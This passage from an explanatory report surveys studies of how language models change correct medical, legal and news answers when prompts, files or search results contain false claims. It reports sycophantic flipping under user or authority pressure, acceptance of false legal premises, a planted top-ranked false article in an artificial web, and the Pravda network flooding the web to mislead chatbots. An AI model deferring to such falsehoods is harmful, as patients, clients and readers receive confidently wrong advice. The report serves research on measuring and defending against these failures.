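| Test | Source of the false information | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues, first question | User | 0.15% | 4.50% |
| Ping and colleagues, challenge | User | 0.41% | 14.12% |
| Zhou and colleagues, one false sentence | Patient | 6.0% | 43.3% |
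| Zhou and colleagues, one false sentence | None given | 41.7% | 84.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, one false sentence | Authority | 47.1% | 94.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, all sentences | All three | 4.2% | 52.0% |

Much of the gap between the headline figures of 51.5% in MedMisBench and 6.99% in Ping and colleagues' study comes from the source of the claim. Ping and colleagues tested only claims by users. The closest equivalent in MedMisBench is a patient's claim, for which GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning had a flip rate of 6.0%. The match isn't perfect, because the patient in MedMisBench is usually someone the prompt describes, not the person talking to the model.

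Counter-evidence also lowers flip rates. In MedMisBench, including a true sentence among the false ones cut the mean flip rate from 51.5% to 18.7%. Ping and colleagues included counter-evidence in half of their trials by supplying the verified answer.

The answer format probably matters too, although neither study tests this directly. In a multiple-choice question, the model must pick one option, and if the false sentence sways that choice, the whole answer counts as wrong. In a written answer, the model can acknowledge the user's claim, explain the usual view and still pass. But written answers aren't always safer. When given no trial reports, the models in Mo and colleagues' study expressed uncertainty less often in free text than in multiple-choice answers, where "uncertain" was one of the options.

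The questions also differ. MedQuAD questions ask for general information, such as the symptoms of a disease, and the five models answered 90.0% of them correctly before any challenge, so a false claim usually contradicts something they can already answer correctly. MedMisBench questions often depend on one detail of a case, and the benchmark includes only those for which the researchers could create a natural-sounding falsehood. Even within MedQuAD, the rate was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk of it, and between 1.8% and 5.5% for other types.

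Finally, the studies tested different models, and GPT-OSS-120B's very low rates account for much of the lower end of the range. The newest models in MedMisBench date from April 2026, and Ping and colleagues tested no commercial models. Nobody appears to have published comparable medical results for models released since July 2026, so these rates may not describe the systems that patients and doctors now use.

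### How often real questions contain false assumptions

A flip rate measures the risk when false information is present, but the overall risk also depends on how often it is present. Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *What Patients Really Ask*, using Google's "People Also Ask" feature, which shows related questions beside search results. They searched for the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States, followed random chains of related questions, and collected 4,012 different questions.

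Of these questions, 16.1% contained a false assumption, such as that metformin, a common diabetes drug, is banned in the US. Another 7.5% implied that someone intended to do something dangerous, such as taking a drug meant for dogs.

These percentages aren't quite the share of patients who hold false beliefs, because the researchers counted each question once, regardless of how many people ask it, and Google's selection may favour surprising questions. The data cover only questions about drugs, mostly in English. GPT-5 classified the questions, although the researchers checked some of its labels against human ones.

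Xiong and colleagues then gave ten models 536 questions that two classifiers agreed were faulty. GPT-5 handled 91% of the false assumptions appropriately, and the weakest model handled 16%. If GPT-5's result held for all such questions, it would miss a false assumption in about 1.4% of the whole collection (9% of 16.1%). However, GPT-5 also judged the answers, and some of the judgments are debatable. The researchers counted it as an error when GPT-5 called 800 mg of ibuprofen generally acceptable for a healthy adult. That exceeds the usual single-dose limit without a prescription, but doctors prescribe it.

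MedGemma 27B shows how much the results depend on the kind of falsehood. It dealt appropriately with 89% of the false assumptions in this test, but in MedMisBench it flipped its answer on 38.0% of questions when the false claim came from a patient and on 80.9% when it came from an authority. Anyone with basic knowledge of metformin can correct the misconception in the question about it. A fabricated hospital protocol is much harder to recognise, and search questions don't show how often such errors occur in medical records.

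Xiong and colleagues also found that a question was more likely to contain a false assumption if it came directly after another question that did (23.5%, compared with 14.9% of the rest). A person who clicks through the suggestions may therefore pick up several related misconceptions before asking a model anything.

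## Law

A legal question usually comes with a file, which may include the client's account, letters from the other side, contracts and earlier rulings. Some of this material is likely to be false, because the two sides disagree and each argues its own case. Even an accurate judgment repeats the losing party's arguments.

The right answer to a legal question also depends on the place and the date. Neighbouring states can have different rules, and legislatures can change them. A new document that contradicts the model's stored knowledge may therefore be right.

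In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can't be faithful to both the prompt and the law when the prompt gets the law wrong. They suggest that correcting the prompt may matter most for people who represent themselves in court, since experienced lawyers may be less vulnerable to a model that accepts the error. An advocate may even want the model to assume a disputed point for the sake of argument.

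### One deadline, two files

In an invented jurisdiction, a client has three years to sue for breach of contract. Her supplier broke their contract on 10 March 2025. Early in 2026, her lawyer gives a language model her file and asks for the last day to sue. The model learned the three-year rule in training.

In the first version, the rule is still in force, but a memo by the client wrongly gives the period as five years. In the second, instead of the memo, the file has a true notice that the legislature has cut the period to two years for breaches from 1 January 2025 onwards.

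| File | Correct deadline | Model that always trusts its memory | Model that always trusts the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memo (five years) | 10 March 2028 | 10 March 2028 | 10 March 2030 |
| True notice (two years) | 10 March 2027 | 10 March 2028 | 10 March 2027 |

The model will get one deadline wrong by two years if it trusts both the memo and the notice, and the other wrong by one year if it ignores both. In each case, it gets the remaining deadline right.

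A better model would treat a client's memo as weak evidence of the law and an official notice as strong evidence. But a memo can misquote a notice, and a genuine notice may not apply to the client's case. For example, if the change covered only breaches from 1 January 2026, the client would still have until 10 March 2028.

A model that can't check the statute could give the earliest date that either source supports, which would protect this client in both versions. But it would be bad advice for the supplier, who wants to know when the risk of a lawsuit has passed. If a false memo gave too short a period, a client might also give up a claim she still had.

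Lexis+ AI, a legal research product from LexisNexis, handled a similar problem well in a test by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), reported in *Hallucination-Free?* They asked whether a six-year limitation period applied to retaliatory dismissal claims under the False Claims Act, a US fraud statute. Congress had since amended the act, and Lexis+ AI explained that the question's premise was mistaken and cited the updated section.

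### False premises in the question

Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 questions with false premises. Some questions asked about a dissenting opinion by a judge who hadn't dissented. Others asked what year a US Supreme Court ruling was overruled, though it never had been. Each test used 1,000 cases. Newer models have since replaced all four.

GPT-4 accepted the false premise of a dissent in 69.1% of Supreme Court cases and 84.2% of appeals court cases, and the false premise of an overruling in 53.1%. PaLM 2 accepted at least 98% of the premises in every test. Llama 2 accepted less than 3%, but the answers that the researchers counted as rejections often included a false statement that a real case or judge didn't exist.

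These figures aren't flip rates, and GPT-4 often can't have known the truth. It was wrong about 80% of the time when asked who wrote the majority opinion in a Supreme Court case, so it probably knew little about who dissented.

Models sometimes accept a premise that they can recognise as false, as with Peng and colleagues' false passages. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) examined cases, not specifically legal ones, in which models had failed to challenge a false assumption. When asked directly whether the assumption was true, the models correctly called it false 51% to 75% of the time. Adding such a question to legal tests would help separate ignorance from deference.

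More recent models still accept some false legal premises. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 misleading questions about Islamic law, and GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted 18% to 25% of the premises, or about 9 to 13. Weaker models accepted more. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little.

Magesh and colleagues tested commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Yet accuracy was highest on the 22 questions with false premises.

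This result is less reassuring than it sounds because some of the premises were absurd, such as the idea that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing light that would otherwise fall on solar panels. For these questions only, the researchers also gave credit for refusals that mentioned finding no relevant sources. A plausible mistake about a filing deadline would be a harder test. The study dates from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards.

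### Altered legislation

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of knowledge drift in law. It uses 1,127 multiple-choice questions built from pairs of European Union acts in which one act affects the other, for instance by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the true texts, and then with altered texts.

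Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the alterations, which had to suggest a wrong answer without stating it. One question concerned catches of two kinds of fish, saithe and herring, in December 1983, when a new regulation governed saithe and an older one still governed herring. The altered text added that the new regulation applied to all fishing voyages and replaced all temporary arrangements, so the regulation seemed to cover herring too. For both the true and altered texts, the prompt included a warning that details might be incomplete or misleading.

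The study doesn't report flip rates, but its accuracy figures imply a minimum. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 13.4% with the altered texts. Even if it had also answered all of that 13.4% correctly from memory, its answers to the other 49.2% changed from right to wrong, a flip rate of about 79%. The last two columns give this minimum for law and for a parallel test on medical exam questions, assuming each model answered the same questions throughout.

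| Model | Law, from memory | Law, true texts | Law, altered texts | Minimum flip rate, law | Minimum flip rate, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 59% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 32% | 81% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 75% | 36% |
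| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 79% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 80% | 78% |

Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy. Six of the seven models scored lower than that with the altered texts, so the alterations must have steered them towards wrong answers and not merely confused them.

The models that gained the most accuracy from the true texts also tended to lose the most from the altered ones. Llama-3.1 8B kept the most accuracy with altered texts but gained the least from true ones. The limitation example involves the same trade-off.

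Altering only part of the context greatly reduced accuracy. With a fifth of the context altered, GPT-OSS 20B answered 35.7% of the legal questions correctly, a lower share than with no context at all.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more fragile in law than in medicine. Their results support this for the two GPT-OSS models, but four of the seven models have a higher minimum flip rate in medicine. The medical test also used machine-written background passages instead of the official texts used for law.

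A more basic difficulty is that the false information was in the legislation itself. A lawyer who read only the altered fishing regulation would probably make the same mistake. The results therefore apply more to forged or corrupted sources than to a client's false remark. The researchers also limited the models' reasoning, setting the GPT-OSS models to low effort and capping Gemini's reasoning at a similar level.

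### Clients, opponents and experts

In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle a client's mistaken story. They took 461 Chinese and US court cases and separated what one party believed from what the court found. A simulated client described the case based on that party's beliefs, and each of 26 models could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. Other language models then graded the memos against the court record.

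GPT-5.5 did best, but scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. It covered 83.7% of the facts in the case and handled 58.3% correctly in the memo. Zhang and colleagues found that models could turn a client's unverified account into analysis that favoured the client. Models also did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to elaborate, although facts are also harder to obtain from such clients.

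GPT-5.5 scored 0.934 on a separate measure of whether the consultation supported the memo's claims. A memo can score well on that measure by repeating the client's mistakes. The test didn't include a version in which the client was right, so it can't show how much of the poor reasoning the false beliefs caused.

A litigant's false claims can cause errors even when the document containing them is genuine. In Magesh and colleagues' study, Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a provision of US law unconstitutional. The tool had attributed to the court an argument that the defendant made and the court rejected.

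False expert opinions in a prompt can also mislead language models. *J&H* (2025) inserted such opinions into criminal-law questions and found that they did the most harm at the beginning or end of the prompt. Adding the most relevant statute made the models more robust but didn't solve the problem. Prompting the models to reason through the elements of a crime sometimes made the problem worse.

### What carries over from medicine

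There is little direct evidence on drift in law. Molfetta and colleagues tested one body of law in one answer format, and their figures give only minimum flip rates. The studies by Dahl, Magesh and Zhang and their colleagues don't compare answers to the same question with and without a false statement.

Some of the medical findings probably apply to law. Invented rules were among the most damaging falsehoods in MedMisBench, and a false limitation period is an invented rule. Models also did better in MedMisBench when a true statement accompanied the false ones, which is consistent with *J&H*, where adding a statute helped.

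The weaker influence of patients' claims is a less reliable guide to law, because a client's memo may cite section numbers and read like professional advice, and an opponent's brief is usually written by a lawyer. The medical flip rates also vary too much with the source of the claim and the type of question to be applied to law.

A legal model also cannot treat a conflict with settled knowledge as strong evidence that a claim is false, because a legislature can change a limitation period by passing a statute. Medical guidelines change too, but no announcement can alter how a drug acts on the kidneys.

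### Invented citations and the duty to check

In the best-known failure of AI in law, a New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 after citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Neither Magesh and colleagues nor Dahl and colleagues mention a false statement in his prompt, so the case is evidence of hallucination, not of knowledge drift.

Invented cases and drifted answers need different checks. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up, but a drifted answer may cite a real statute and agree with everything in the file, so its citation will pass that check. Magesh and colleagues regard errors with real citations as potentially more dangerous than fabrications, because someone has to read the source to notice them. An invented case in one side's brief can also cause drift if it enters the context of a model that the other side uses.

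Lawyers who use AI remain responsible for supervising their work product. Magesh and colleagues cite guidance on using it ethically from the bar associations of California, New York and Florida. By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had also ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law supports its legal claims.

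Disclosing the use of AI wouldn't reveal that an answer had drifted. In the limitation example, the lawyer would need to find the current statute and confirm that it covers a breach on 10 March 2025. The client's memo may be good evidence of what the supplier did, but it can't establish how long the client has to sue.

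## Search and retrieved documents

Finding the current statute usually requires a search, and many systems now run one themselves before they answer. A false page in the results can then have the same effect as the false sentence about Hitchcock.

### From question to answer

In the earlier limitation example, a client had three years to sue. Suppose someone asks a search-based system when that period rose to five years, although it never did. The system typically works in five steps, and a falsehood can displace correct information at each one.

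1. The model turns the question into search terms. Because the user has assumed a period of five years, the terms may include "five years", which favours pages that make the same mistake.
2. A search engine ranks the pages it finds and returns perhaps ten titles with short extracts. If a true page ranks eleventh, the model won't see it without searching again.
3. The model chooses which pages to open. If it stops after a false one, it never learns that the others disagree.
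4. The model combines what it has read. When pages conflict, it has to decide which to believe, and it may count copies of one mistake as separate evidence.
5. The system may attach a level of confidence, which can be high even when a false page has made the answer wrong.

On ordinary news questions, most mistakes happen before the model has retrieved the right page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. The researchers asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News stories in six regional services and sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it had answered from a page on the same topic that gave different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are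 Indian, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it. This is less reassuring if they also find a false page that contradicts the correct one.

### One false article at the top

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested that situation by building small artificial webs to which they could add one false page at a time. They used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, covering laws, companies and court cases that don't exist. They prepared 587 questions with exact answers. Before the test, they asked GPT-5 each question four times without search and discarded any it answered correctly at least twice.

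Six OpenAI models could search this material and open any article, for up to 100 rounds per question. The prompt warned them that some articles might contain fabrications and advised them to compare sources. Each model attempted every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article inserted as the top result of its first search. The true articles remained available throughout.

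One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on autonomous agents in financial markets. At least four independent articles gave the right figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a made-up study, and claimed that the $2.5 million figure came from an earlier draft of the law. A reader who believed that claim would have a reason to dismiss the true articles. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and gave the same wrong answer.

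The table shows accuracy in both conditions. The last column is the fall as a share of the starting figure.

| Model | Ordinary results | False article first | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The two smallest models answered almost no questions correctly even with ordinary search results, so their scores can't measure the false article's effect. OpenAI has since replaced all six models.

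The false article hardly changed how much the models searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls (searches and opened articles) with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. Searching more might not have helped, since GPT-5 made 162 calls on one timeline question and still put the events in the wrong order. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell, and calibration error rose in all four models that could do the task.

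The scoring counts an abstention as a failure. After ten calls on one question, o1 replied that the data was too incomplete to support an answer, which Shah and Ozgur call "epistemic paralysis". The criticism is fair because the articles did contain the answer, but in medicine or law that reply would be much safer than a confident wrong figure.

Shah and Ozgur's benchmark measures how well models judge conflicting sources. It doesn't measure knowledge drift in the strict sense, because they chose questions that the models couldn't answer from memory. A model that has stored the right answer has additional evidence against a false article, so its losses might be smaller. But people often use search for things a model couldn't have learned in training, such as a rule that changed last month.

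The experiment shows that one false article ranked first is enough to do great damage. It doesn't show that the rank is the reason, because Shah and Ozgur didn't test the same article lower in the results. They hypothesize that models treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. The article's content may matter as much. Shah and Ozgur designed the questions to require evidence from several true articles, but the false article addressed the topic directly and could supply a complete answer by itself.

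Some of the other material was also false, although the paper describes the intervention as one false article among thousands of truthful sources. By design, 43% of the websites had low credibility, and the worlds contained other made-up claims. This may partly explain why even GPT-5 got only 65.1% right under ordinary conditions.

People did far better than the models with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article first. Shah and Ozgur offer this only as evidence that the questions are answerable. The comparison with the models probably favors the people, because the same person apparently answered each question under both conditions and could have found the right answer before seeing the false article. The description also leaves something out, because 93% is not a possible score on 50 questions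 with one answer each.

### A disease that didn't exist

In the artificial worlds, a model could always have found the truth by reading further. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team created a subject on which every page was false. They invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened eyelids, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

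The preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake. In one, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and crediting a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*. The methods section stated that the entire paper was made up. The disease's name was also wrong for an eye condition, because doctors use "mania" only in psychiatry.

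The abstract of *Bixonimania* looks much more like ordinary research. It describes a randomised trial with 50 participants, some of whom received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. A specialist might notice that the stated wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, span green to red light. But a system that retrieved only the abstract would miss the plain admission in the methods section.

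Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes an April 2026 Nature report on how chatbots answered questions about the invented disease, bixonimania. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

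Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data, which developers collect from the web. For the earliest answers, however, the chatbots very probably found the pages by searching. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. Later answers could have come from training data or search.

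When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. A patient who did the same would have arrived at a false diagnosis through sensible questions.

People missed the clues too. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Dark circles are a real complaint, but the paper also cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more credible to the chatbots. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March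 2026. The preprint server withdrew the *Bixonimania* preprint on 10 April, three days after Nature's report and almost two years after posting it.

Several chatbots have since started calling the disease fake. This is weak evidence that their judgment has improved, because a search for the disease's name now returns articles about the hoax.

### How often chatbots repeat false claims

Bixonimania shows that chatbots can repeat one carefully planted falsehood. Audits try to measure how often chatbots do this, usually by asking them about false claims in the news.

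*Stochastic lies*, an early academic audit published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in 2024, tested three search-based chatbots on Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. In October 2023, the researchers ran each of 28 prompts four times on each chatbot. Google's Bard fully agreed with the experts' answers in 73% of cases, Perplexity in 64% and Microsoft's Bing Chat in 56%. The same prompt often produced an accurate answer in one run and an inaccurate one in the next, so testing each prompt only once would have been unreliable. Some disagreements with the experts weren't clear errors. For example, the researchers accepted a range of 120,000 to 240,000 for Russian military deaths, although no agreed figure existed.

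NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has since run the best-known series of audits. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The news site The Decoder reports that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after they gained access to live web search. The table also includes figures for 11 chatbots from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

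| Month | Repeated the false claim | Didn't answer | Corrected it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Much of the near-doubling came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. Corrections also became more common. Whether users were better off depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer.

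The July figures are a reason to doubt that there was a steady trend. Chatbots repeated falsehoods 20% of the time that month and 35% the next, a change almost as large as the one over the whole year. The choice of claims probably explains much of the jump. NewsGuard's percentages for individual chatbots are consistent with 30 prompts each, or ten claims in three versions. ChatGPT's 40% in August 2025 therefore represents about 12 false answers, and a sample of 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

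Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three prompt versions as neutral, leading and malicious. A leading question assumes that the false claim is true, while a malicious prompt is written as if by someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's overall rate therefore combines cases where a chatbot misleads a person who wants the truth with cases where it helps someone spread a false claim. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots.

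A newer test left out the malicious prompts and added a comparison with ordinary search. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to choose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. In July 2026, they asked six popular chatbots with web access a neutral and a leading question about each story. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake.

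NPR also compared how often each kind of tool failed to challenge the false story at all. Search engines failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Bing's summaries failed to correct the false story most of the time, but Google's usually corrected it. The comparison may favor the search engines, because a user could still click a false link when an accurate one was available.

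A chatbot can include the right information and still mislead. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count such answers as successful corrections. Google objected that many of the supposed failures gave useful context, and that the questions were rare and didn't represent normal use.

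That second objection is reasonable, since a test made up entirely of known falsehoods shows what happens when users ask about one, not how often ordinary users get false answers. Google said it had already updated some answers, and Bing stopped producing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore produce better results even if the systems handled new falsehoods no better.

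The Stanford audit included a harder test of false premises. For four days, the researchers changed one detail in each question about US and Canadian news, such as who made a statement. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so on at least a quarter of them it flagged the false premise and still chose a wrong answer.

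These results come from multiple-choice questions about a single news organisation. Some AI companies respect the BBC's restrictions on collecting its articles, which puts their chatbots at a disadvantage in this audit. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy was 16% to 17% lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, used a different method that shows how much models' answers depend on the pages available. From February 2026, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims just before and again after publishing articles on them. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, many about fake or mislabelled images. After publication, every model that had treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real gave a corrected answer. However, two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth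 as real. Grok corrected one false claim about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

Full Fact gives no total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. Google complained that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its public Gemini website consistently rejected the same claims. But Full Fact had published its corrections by the time Google tried the claims.

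All these audits count false answers, but they don't measure what a chatbot would have answered without search. For breaking news, it usually couldn't have known the answer. The results are therefore evidence about how chatbots judge what they find online, much like the results from the artificial worlds.

### When copies look like confirmation

A model that finds the same claim on several pages may treat those pages as independent reports. If the pages were all copied from one source, they add no more evidence than the repeated sentences in the Kubrick calculation. Search results rarely show which pages are copies.

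The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, exploits this on a large scale. The Decoder reports that the sites aim to flood the internet with material for AI systems to pick up. One of the network's stories claimed that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the claim in August 2025, six repeated it as fact.

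Mass copying of a false claim doesn't guarantee that chatbots will repeat it. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, either by repeating them or by not answering. The corresponding rates in NewsGuard's general audits were 40% in June and 25% in July. The claims differed from month to month, so these figures can't isolate the effect of copying, but they don't suggest that the network's claims were unusually effective.

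Copies can also crowd out other pages. If seven of ten search results repeat one false report, the model gets at most three alternatives unless it searches again. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few, according to NPR. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, or they may be more common on subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered.

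Counting the pages that support each claim would have helped in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, where several independent articles supported the truth and usually only one article was false. On the open web, the same rule could favour whoever publishes the most copies, so it is better to count a claim's independent origins. By the end of 2024, bixonimania had two blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed paper supporting it, but all five traced back to the same team in Gothenburg.

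Excluding propaganda sites wouldn't remove every false claim from the context, because reputable outlets repeat such claims to correct them. In the 2023 audit, Kremlin-affiliated sources made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references, yet 36% of its answers didn't fully agree with the experts. *Stochastic lies* suggests that a model may take a false claim from a reliable article, leave out the correction, and attribute the claim to that article.

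Blocked material can also reappear on another site. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

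## Safeguards, and the need to accept true corrections

Blocking unreliable websites doesn't stop a false claim that a user types in or a mistake in a patient's file. Other safeguards act once the falsehood is in the context, by changing the instructions, adding evidence, removing messages or retraining the model. Each has reduced flips in at least one test. But a safeguard that makes a model less likely to change its answers may also make it reject true corrections.

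### Warning the model

The easiest safeguard to add is a few sentences in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading, and told them to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge.

They tested the warning on 600 MedMisBench questions, each with one false sentence. The third column gives the flip rates for the same questions without the warning, from a run they had done for a different experiment.

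| Model | Flip rate, no warning | Flip rate, no warning (other run) | Flip rate, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 62.3% | 63.8% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 39.0% | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 57.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report reductions of 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points. Compared with the other run, Gemini's reduction is slightly larger, but Claude's is only 6.5 points and Qwen's 3.9. The warning that the context might be false clearly helped Gemini, but Gemini still lost almost half of its right answers.

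The warning may also lower accuracy on clean questions, which have no added sentence. Gemini's clean accuracy was 81.5% with the warning and between 84.2% and 86.0% in three runs without it. In a clean question, the case itself is the only medical context after the warning, and Gemini may have given it less weight. The other two models showed no clear drop.

Other instructions have done less. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told a small model, Qwen3-4B, not to change its answer without a reason. It then gave up 7.3% of its right answers when challenged, compared with 7.9% without the instruction. Mo and colleagues told models to act as experienced clinicians who review medical evidence, but the models accepted absurd treatments just as readily.

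### Letting the model search

Zhou and colleagues also gave two Gemini models a search tool. The models had to plan a search, open pages, check that the sources supported the answer and cite them. This test used only the MedMisBench questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Search cut the flip rate from 81.5% to 16.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 78.3% to 40.7% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

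The percentages come from only 93 questions, few of which the models could answer. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 22 of the 27 questions it had answered correctly. With search, it flipped on 5 of 31. Flash-Lite flipped on 18 of 23 without search and 11 of 27 with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement is too large to be chance, but the rates are imprecise.

Search raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's clean accuracy only from 29.0% to 33.3%, so it seems to have helped mainly by letting the model check the false sentence, not by supplying answers the model didn't know. The instruction to verify sources may also account for some of the benefit, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

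Flash-Lite may have had trouble choosing between claims rather than finding evidence. When the prompt already included a true sentence among the false ones, search lowered its flip rate only from 34.8% to 33.3%.

The test also favoured search somewhat, because a language model had invented the benchmark's false sentences and the web probably had few pages repeating them. Search can introduce a falsehood, as it did in Shah and Ozgur's artificial web. And if someone invents a protocol for a particular hospital, a web search may find nothing that confirms or refutes it.

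### Supplying the verified answer

In half of their medical trials, Ping and colleagues approximated perfect retrieval by putting the verified answer in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator sets before the conversation starts. When the user's first question contained a false claim, the models adopted the claim in 3.73% of cases without the verified answer and 1.34% with it. When the user challenged a correct answer, the rates were 7.80% without the verified answer and 6.30% with it.

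The researchers also used a statistical model to account for differences between questions and between language models. They estimated that the odds of adopting the falsehood were 4.93 times as high without the verified answer as with it in first questions, and 2.30 times as high in challenges.

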